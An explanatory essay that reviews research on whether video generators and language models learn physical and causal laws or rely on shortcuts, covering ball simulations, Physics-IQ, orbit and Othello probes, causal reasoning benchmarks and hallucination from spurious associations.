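A video generator has to continue a scene as well as compose it. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video generators learn the laws of motion, using simulated videos of coloured balls. Each video shows a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways as it falls.

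They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos per scenario. The three main models had 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters, and they used a fourth, with 456 million, for selected tests. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then located the balls and compared their velocities with those in the simulator.

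The training videos had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. For the out-of-distribution tests, Kang and colleagues used speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, radii outside the training range, or both.

Within the training range, the models were nearly perfect. For constant motion, the velocity error was 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data and 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most. The measurement is inexact, so real simulator videos also had an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the larger model's error rose to 0.427. A model that slowed a ball from speed 5 to the highest training speed of 4 would have an error of 1.

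Scale did not help with the unfamiliar speeds and sizes. As the number of videos increased, the middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. The 456-million-parameter model did no better. The other two scenarios showed the same pattern.

The model could have predicted the motion of the constant-speed balls from the law of inertia alone, by keeping each ball at the speed it has in the opening frames. The training videos also fit a narrower rule that works only for speeds between 1 and 4, and adding more videos from that range does not help the model tell the two rules apart.

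Another experiment suggests that the models imitated similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower balls. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the training set also included mirrored videos, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the opening frames.

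Kang and colleagues suggest that the reversed videos were the closest match for a slow ball, but they weren't the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from a training ball moving right at 2.5, and by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. If the model does match cases, it must use some other measure of similarity, perhaps how much the frames overlap.

### Which attribute wins

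Kang and colleagues then tested which attributes the models preserve when an example does not match anything in the training data. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the object's color and changed its shape. The blue ball turned into a blue square immediately after the opening frames, and the red square turned into a red ball.

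All the training videos fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that blue objects are squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model followed the second rule and turned the ball into a square.

The same kind of test with other pairs of attributes gave this order, from the most to the least likely to stay unchanged:

colour > size > velocity > shape.

After training on small red balls and large blue ones, for instance, the model changed the size and kept the colour in all 202 test cases. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it sped up slow blue balls. Its predictions were accurate when all the balls were red and colour no longer conflicted with the other attribute.

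Parts of the order depend on the setting. The model kept size over velocity when each had only two extreme values, but usually kept both when the values covered continuous ranges. Kang and colleagues explain the order by the number of pixels that must change. Recolouring a ball alters nearly every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. To test this, they replaced the squares with rings, because filling in a ring changes many pixels. A red ring then sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so the model no longer always kept the colour. This supports their explanation and means that the order is not fixed for video models.

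### New combinations and gaps in the data

In the same study, Kang and colleagues found a kind of generalisation that improved with more training data. They used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, which gives 70 possible combinations. They reserved ten combinations for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

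| Model size | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations rather than just the amount of video. Their experiment did not separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the largest training set was ten times the size of the smallest. But variety is the more likely cause of the improvement, because a hundredfold increase in videos of single balls had not improved results for speeds outside the training range.

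The models could also combine events. In one training set, some videos showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and others showed the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model correctly continued scenes in which both objects moved. In another experiment, the training videos of bounces contained no red ball, and in the generated videos the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

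Interpolation also worked, within limits. In collision experiments, Kang and colleagues left blocks of speed combinations out of the training data. Errors stayed small when the training data surrounded the missing block, but became large when the block lay outside the range of the training data. On the project's website, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, they conclude that the models interpolate well "even when the data are extremely sparse".

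The results for single balls contradict such a general claim. A model trained only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4 shifted intermediate speeds towards one of those ranges. With a narrower gap, or with some middle speeds in the training set, the model interpolated correctly for most speeds. Being inside the training range is therefore not always enough, and the distance to the nearest training examples also matters.

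### Real videos and Physics-IQ

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and research models on real scenes. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 396 videos of 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment.

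VideoPoet, given several opening frames, had the highest physics score of the eight model versions, at 29.5. Sora, OpenAI's first video model, scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realism and the physics score had no significant correlation across the eight versions, but with so few versions, only a strong correlation would have been detectable.

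A model can score low for reasons other than poor physics. Sora often cut to another shot or moved the camera despite instructions not to, and the benchmark penalises both. Motamed and colleagues expected a later version that followed those instructions to score substantially higher.

Some individual errors are clearer signs of a shortcut, because the model followed a common association instead of what the opening frames implied. In an early trial, the model Lumiere received a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. In a scene where someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 added a candle, which the match then lit.

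The pool table case also limits what we can infer from the order of attributes in the ball experiments. Colour was the attribute most likely to stay the same in those experiments, but it was the one that changed on the pool table.

### Current video models

Scores on Physics-IQ have risen since then. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 20.9 for the open model Wan 2.1 and 38.3 for its successor, Wan 2.2.

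Some of that progress may be an artefact of the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 test videos and found that 69 had unclear prompts. Some were wrong, and others left out information that a person would need to predict the outcome, such as how fast a ball was rolling. In 59 videos, the score also counted movement unrelated to the physical effect, such as the motion of the apparatus.

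Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults and compared six models. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Removing the irrelevant movement lowered every model's score, but it lowered Wan 2.2's the most, so part of its earlier lead had not come from better physics. Clearer prompts helped Sora 2 more than any other model, largely by reducing unwanted camera motion, but it came fifth. They also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

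Other benchmarks score the content of a video separately from its physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt down into questions that a model then answers about the generated video:

| Model | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The models usually show the right objects but often get their physical interactions wrong. The automatic physics scores are less reliable than the others because they agreed less closely with human ratings.

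*PVBench* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. The models generally scored lower on physics than on visual quality and prompt following, and they were particularly weak on mechanics and conservation laws. Some of the models that led on appearance ranked lower on physics, so the gap isn't only due to physics questions being harder for every model.

### How far the toy simulations apply

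The ball experiments show that a video model can predict almost perfectly within its training range without having learned the law behind the motion, but we can't infer from them which scenes a current model will get wrong. Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch because they could not know whether the internet videos used to train existing models included similar scenes. People who test commercial models have the same problem. If a model continues a row of dominoes incorrectly, the scene may lie outside its training data, or a common association may have overridden the opening frames.

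Kang and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion (2023), by fine-tuning it on the videos of single balls. Its error was 0.05 for speeds within the training range and 0.91 for speeds outside it, so pretraining on real videos did not make it follow the law of inertia. But it did worse than a model trained from scratch even at familiar speeds, so it may simply have adapted badly to such plain scenes.

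Shortcuts should also be less extreme in models trained on real videos, which are more varied than the toy data. Real blue objects come in many shapes, so these models have evidence against the link between color and shape that turned balls into squares. The experiment with falling objects is probably the closest to this situation, and its errors became much rarer as the training data became more varied. A model trained on a broad range of videos may also need to extrapolate less often.

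Text prompts add a complication absent from the main ball experiments. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or followed a prompt that mentions the fall. Physics-IQ reduces this problem by using prompts that describe the set-up without revealing the outcome.

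A model may generate a physically wrong video even when it has the relevant information. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video diffusion models contain a clear signal of whether a video is physically plausible, even when the models' own videos break the same physical laws. Similarly, on the HANS test, BERT could tell subjects from objects but did not use the distinction to judge what followed from a sentence. Researchers can read the plausibility signal from a video model, but this alone does not establish that the model uses it to generate videos.

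## Does a model that predicts well learn the causes behind its data?

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton explained the orbit with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned something like either account, and its predictions alone do not show which. Researchers have tested this by giving trained networks new tasks that depend on the underlying causes and by asking language models causal questions.

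### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network that has learned how a system works should use that knowledge when it learns something new about the system from a few examples. To test whether a network does this, they fine-tuned it many times on small artificial datasets, a method they call an inductive bias probe.

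Their simplest system is a line of five positions. The network first learns to predict sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start at position 1. For the probe, Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 different labellings and compared the network's answers on new sequences in two ways:

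- Same state, same answer: "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3, so they should always get the same label.
- Different state, different answer: sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels, because the labels are random.

Both measures are needed because a network that always answers 0 is perfect on the first but useless on the second. Vafa and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

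### Planetary orbits and false laws of gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and its squared error was about 1/6,000 of what it would have been if every prediction had simply repeated the planet's last position.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict simple functions of a solar system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also predicted the force on each planet in our own solar system poorly when given 1% of the true values.

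They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

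Three of the five laws did not include the distance. A simple comparison model given the true state recovered the right law from every sample.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search could return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample.

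The task was also harder for the transformer than for the comparison model. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so it is difficult to infer from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about the masses, and the law they found was again false. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. These results uphold the main finding that accurate orbit prediction did not give this network a usable notion of force.

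This does not conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the network only had to continue undisturbed orbits, not make good decisions under interventions.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the remaining points were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems.

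### Lattices and Othello

The other tests used the line of positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, and the board game Othello. Networks learned Othello from 20 million games, each written as a list of moves, without ever seeing a board. After training, their most probable next move was legal more than 99% of the time. These are the probe scores:

| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
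|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the lattice, every network's top prediction was always legal. This is weak evidence of understanding, because "stay" is legal everywhere and a network could get a perfect score by always predicting it. The Othello result is more surprising. Legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board, yet when the transformer learned the game, its score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

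Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states that have the same legal moves. On the lattice, for instance, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. In Othello, the transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when the moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

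A network must retain more than this grouping. To predict moves accurately, it has to distinguish position 2 from position 3, because the difference determines when the next "left" becomes illegal. The same paper has evidence that pretraining gave the networks useful information about the Othello board. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the task of deciding which colour has more pieces. The probe uses a less natural task, predicting a random label for each board, and a network may encode a great deal about a board without representing it as a single unit.

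### How design choices affect what the network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to three design choices in the original transformer. The first was to cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat every bin as a separate token. Each token starts training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. If it doesn't, it can't calculate the distance that the law of gravity requires.

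Liu and colleagues checked how much of this map the published transformer had learned by looking for a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers representing each token, that gives the token's true coordinate. The best probe had an R² of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect match. In smaller experiments with points moving along a line, the unexplained part, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, reducing the number of bins from 1,024 to 128 would make the unexplained part about 16 times smaller. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

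With ordinary numbers, small errors grow as the network's predictions become its later inputs, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had chosen tokens because they worked better than numbers. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of data they tested.

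These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce a Newtonian model. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how many past positions the network could see. They used linear probes again, this time to look inside the network for forces and for the measurements of an ellipse:

| Past positions available | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
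| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

The equations of motion explain this difference. If observations are a short time Δ apart, then approximately

next position = 2 · current position − previous position + Δ² · acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate the bend, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

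Fitting an ellipse is also less sensitive to noise. For a circular orbit with radius 1 and Δ = 0.2, in the simulation's units, the bend is about 0.04. If each position has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the straight-line part has an error of about 0.22, more than five times the bend. A network that receives many positions can average out much of this noise.

### What the reply concedes and what it refutes

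Liu and colleagues show that ordinary transformers can form a force-like representation when they learn to predict positions. Their network did not need a formula for gravity, but its context had to be limited to two positions. They chose this limit because they knew that Newton's equations require no more than two.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network with the longer context predicted better but represented force less precisely. An engineer who selected networks by accuracy would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses. Fitting an ellipse and calculating force both work for undisturbed orbits, but their predictions would differ if a passing object nudged a planet onto a new path. The older positions would then belong to the wrong ellipse, while a network that uses only the last two positions could be right again two observations later. They expect a force-based model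 to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues' evidence is also narrower than that of Vafa and colleagues. Every system in their orbit dataset has the same central mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and the network did not have to learn how the force changes with mass. They also did not repeat the transfer test, so it is unknown whether their network would use its representation of force in a new task.

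### Boards and maps inside the network

Probes of this kind supply much of the evidence that networks model the world. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nanda and others in which simple probes recovered the Othello board from a network trained only on moves. How well the probes worked depended on whether they described pieces as black and white or in relation to the player whose turn it was. Liu and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that projecting a language model's internal representations onto a suitable plane produces a map of the world.

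These findings count against the view that prediction teaches a network only surface patterns. But they are compatible with poor transfer, because a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use when it is fine-tuned on a new task. Similarly, some video generators had internal states that indicated physical plausibility, yet their videos broke physical laws. Experiments that edit a network's internal representation of a game board and check whether its predicted moves change accordingly give stronger evidence that the network uses the information.

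A map is also different from a causal model. A network can store the locations of a thousand cities without representing what would happen if someone closed a port in one of them. A representation of the Othello board is closer to a causal model, because the positions of the pieces determine which moves are legal.

### Causes from correlations

Language models also learn from text about causes, so researchers can ask them causal questions. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested reasoning without help from remembered facts. Each problem in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists which correlations hold among two to six variables with names like A and B. The model must then decide whether a causal claim follows, assuming there are no hidden variables.

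Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only one causal graph fits, in which A and B both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose that all three correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: a chain from A through B to C, the same chain in reverse, and B as a common cause of A and C. "A directly causes B" is true in only one of them, so it is not a valid conclusion.

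Only about 15% of the test claims are valid, so a model that rejects every claim is about 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it identifies. GPT-4 scored 29.1, barely better than the 26.4 from calling every claim valid. Random guessing scored 20.4. The best of the 17 models, an older classifier trained for natural language inference, scored 33.4.

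Fine-tuning on more than 200,000 examples raised the scores greatly, but they fell when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims or reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y:

| Fine-tuned model | Original questions | Reworded | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, already trained on MultiNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.3 | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
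| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

Neither change affects the right answer, so this is clear evidence of shortcuts. One shortcut may come from how Jin and colleagues built the data, since they allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, a claim that a later letter causes an earlier one is never valid, and reversing the alphabet reverses that rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa's score also fell from 98.7 to 70.4 on questions about common causes, where the order of the two letters should not matter.

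Later models did better with guidance. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led five models through the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, and the improvement persisted after renaming and rewording. The algorithm removes links between independent variables, identifies common effects, determines the directions of the remaining links where possible, and checks the claim against every graph that still fits.

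In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave the same algorithm to reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 with all the steps in one prompt and 83.8 with a separate prompt for each step. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 64.6 to 79.8 with the same change. So the models could carry out much of the reasoning, but these results do not show that they would choose the right method without being told.

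### Causal parrots

Correct answers about familiar causes are harder to interpret. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models recite causal facts from their training text. A scientist can discover that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places, whereas a language model can repeat the conclusion from Wikipedia, along with false claims from other pages.

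To make this precise, they describe text as the output of a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about other causal models. In one of their examples, chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes correlate strongly across countries, presumably because wealth increases both. Data on these two variables alone cannot show whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates, but a writer can state in an article that it would not.

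A model can learn from such statements without violating the causal hierarchy theorem. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because a proof would require tracing the facts in the training text and showing that they are the best answers by the training loss.

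Zečević and colleagues' experiments leave the conjecture open. On short chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and 100% after seeing worked examples. GPT-4 answered 100% correctly without examples. Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on their questions, which were already online. That is possible, but if every success can be explained by earlier exposure to the questions, researchers can test the conjecture only with new problems.

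The claim that language models "cannot be causal" is also in tension with the paper's own definition, under which a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. A model could meet this definition by reciting a fact. The practical concern is how it answers when nobody has written the answer down.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

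*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to penalise models that match familiar wording. It pairs questions that concern the same events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether increasing umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong.

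A model also can't infer the answer from the template alone, because half the pairs use events with a different causal structure, such as typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week. For these pairs, the answer to the first type of question is "yes", because practice increases typing speed, and the answer to the second is "no".

The benchmark covers common-cause, chain and common-effect structures. Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions about each structure. In the table, "hidden reasoning" means that training gradually stopped requiring the model to reproduce the reasoning steps.

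| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Hidden reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

They interpret the low scores after answer-only training as reliance on similar wording. But a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would score close to 0%, and this model scored about the same as it did before fine-tuning. The result shows that the model learned little from the answers, but not that it relied on similar wording.

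Reasoning improves results on this test, but the gains may not reflect a general skill. The reasoning text in the training set describes the causal structure of events that reappear in the test, so the model could partly be reproducing that structure from its training data. When Wang and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences before the reasoning, accuracy fell by 16 points on average with written reasoning and by 9 points with hidden reasoning.

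### Current models on causal questions

The results for newer models depend heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions about causal graphs and probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it, but a random forest, a simple classifier given only superficial features of the questions, reached 87% after training on examples. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

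When Clarke and colleagues removed the causal graph and background information from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. They take this as a sign that the models use shortcuts. But the drop would also be small for a model that uses the graph when it is there and makes a sensible guess when it isn't, since guesses work so well on this test. Other results are harder to explain this way. In one question, for example, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0%.

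On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, the leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to chance. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, so the scores may understate what the models can do when they write out their reasoning.

Language models do much better on a more realistic test. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new causal model for each problem, along with a story that describes it and a table of data. The language model can write and run code, and it must decline to answer when the causal effect cannot be determined. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with discrete answers, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, GPT-5.5 81.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 68.6%, though safety refusals affected Fable's score.

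Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Still, a score of 96% on new problems is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that language models only recite causal facts. GPT-6 Astra may have learned the methods from textbooks, but it had to apply them to situations that no textbook describes. The story supplies the causal structure, so CausalDS tests whether a model can work out the consequences of known causes, not whether it could discover those causes.

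### Why mathematical proofs do not settle the question

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their proofs were new, so language models can do more than repeat what they have read. These results are weaker evidence about whether a language model has the right causal model of medicine, economics or planetary motion.

A model can be trained with feedback from a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A developer can let the model attempt the same problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. Success under such training shows what a model can learn when errors are reliably detected, but it is weak evidence of what a model learns by predicting data.

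The other reason is that a proof starts from agreed assumptions, whereas a causal question is often about which assumptions are true. In the cow photograph example, a checker could confirm that the adjustment formula follows if the region causes both the animal and the background. It could not confirm that the region does cause both, because all three causal stories are logically consistent and fit the photographs equally well. Corr2Cause is closer to mathematics because it rules out hidden causes and a program can compute every answer. A model could therefore, in principle, train to a perfect score and still fail to identify what causes what in a hospital's records.

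In some domains, a simulator can check the model's predictions by computing what an action would do, and reward the model when it is right. The model can then learn about interventions, but it learns the causes that the programmers built into the simulator, including any they got wrong.

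## How do shortcuts affect the reliability of generated outputs?

Most people who use a generative model have no proof checker or simulator to test its outputs, so they judge text by how it reads and images by how they look. A shortcut can make the content wrong without making the text read worse or the image look worse. Researchers have found such errors in factual answers, long conversations and written explanations. The spurious associations behind these errors can also spread when one model's outputs are used to train another.

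### False statements that follow an association

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Many tools for detecting it rely on the model being less certain when it guesses. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a spurious association makes a guess look certain.

In one study, researchers wrote fictional biographies for 20,000 people and trained small language models on half of them. Each attribute, such as birthplace, matched the one linked to the person's surname with probability ρ and was otherwise random. The researchers then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of invented people who differed from them only in the middle name. They tested whether five detection methods, which used the model's probabilities, attention or internal states,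 could tell the two groups apart. Some did well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9.

To see why the drop occurs, suppose there are 200 possible cities. If surname and city are unrelated, a model can give any one city a probability of only 0.5% for an invented person, compared with almost 100% for the city of a person it has memorised. When ρ is 0.9, the surname alone justifies a probability of about 90% for the linked city, so the probabilities for invented and memorised people are much closer.

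Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had read about. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth that size.

One theoretical result concerns kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In its setting, the label is 99% predictable in some regions of the data and random in others. Given enough data, a model that fits every training example and still generalises well will be highly confident about new examples in the predictable regions, so a confidence threshold cannot distinguish these new examples from training examples.

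This confidence is reasonable as a forecast, because it would be right 99% of the time. The theorem and the biography experiment both show that confidence doesn't distinguish remembered facts from educated guesses, which is a different task from distinguishing true statements from false ones. In practice, the model presents the guess as a fact, and the answer is false for people who don't fit the pattern.

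To test deployed models, Wang, Dong and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

J = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either.

The models, including GPT-5, answered more confidently and consistently when J was higher. In tests of two open models, most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J. J doesn't distinguish spurious associations from genuine ones, so these results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than those from the biographies.

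When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The researchers conclude that her profession influenced the answer more than her identity did. However, Adve's name also has a higher J with the wrong answer (0.0006 compared with 0.0002), so her profession may not be the only source of the error.

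*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which popular facts suppress rarer ones. Each tenfold increase in the facts' relative popularity adds about the same number of percentage points to the hallucination rate, which also rises with model size.

Image generators make related errors. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures that never contained more than one triangle, one square and one pentagon, yet some generated pictures had two pentagons. Models trained only on five-fingered hands sometimes generated hands with six. These errors show that a model can learn what the parts look like and still break a rule that held in every training image, though the researchers did not trace them to a particular spurious association.

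### A model's own output as evidence

People usually write down a fact because they know it, so a language model that learns from their text can treat a statement as evidence that it is true. This is a mistake when the model produced the statement itself by guessing.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize was, learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real probability is one half. The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result.

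A second example in the same paper shows how the error can persist despite contrary evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it on 60% of turns, and each of the others on 10%. The model was trained on recordings of such games but has no information about which machine is best in the current one, so it initially assigns each machine a 20% probability of being the best.

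Suppose the model plays machine 3. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If it treats the choice as an intervention, do(A = 3), the choice tells it nothing and only the payout counts. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

| What the model has seen | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
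|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 60% | 20% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |

After a loss, the model should lower its estimate for machine 3. Instead, the estimate rises from 20% to 33%, which makes the model more likely to play that machine again. In three sample games of 20 rounds, Ortega and colleagues found that a model making this error settled on the wrong machine twice, and in one of those games it played that machine 19 times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three games.

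One proposal for teaching a model this distinction is to let it act during training while an expert watches. The model predicts the expert's next move, makes its own move and continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals the move they would have made, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that move. Since the model's own moves don't depend on the hidden facts, it learns not to treat those moves as evidence about them.

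This method needs an expert who can respond to new situations, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the model had made a different move from the recorded one. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, which more recordings of the same kind cannot solve. They add that the error is small if the context already reveals what the expert knew.

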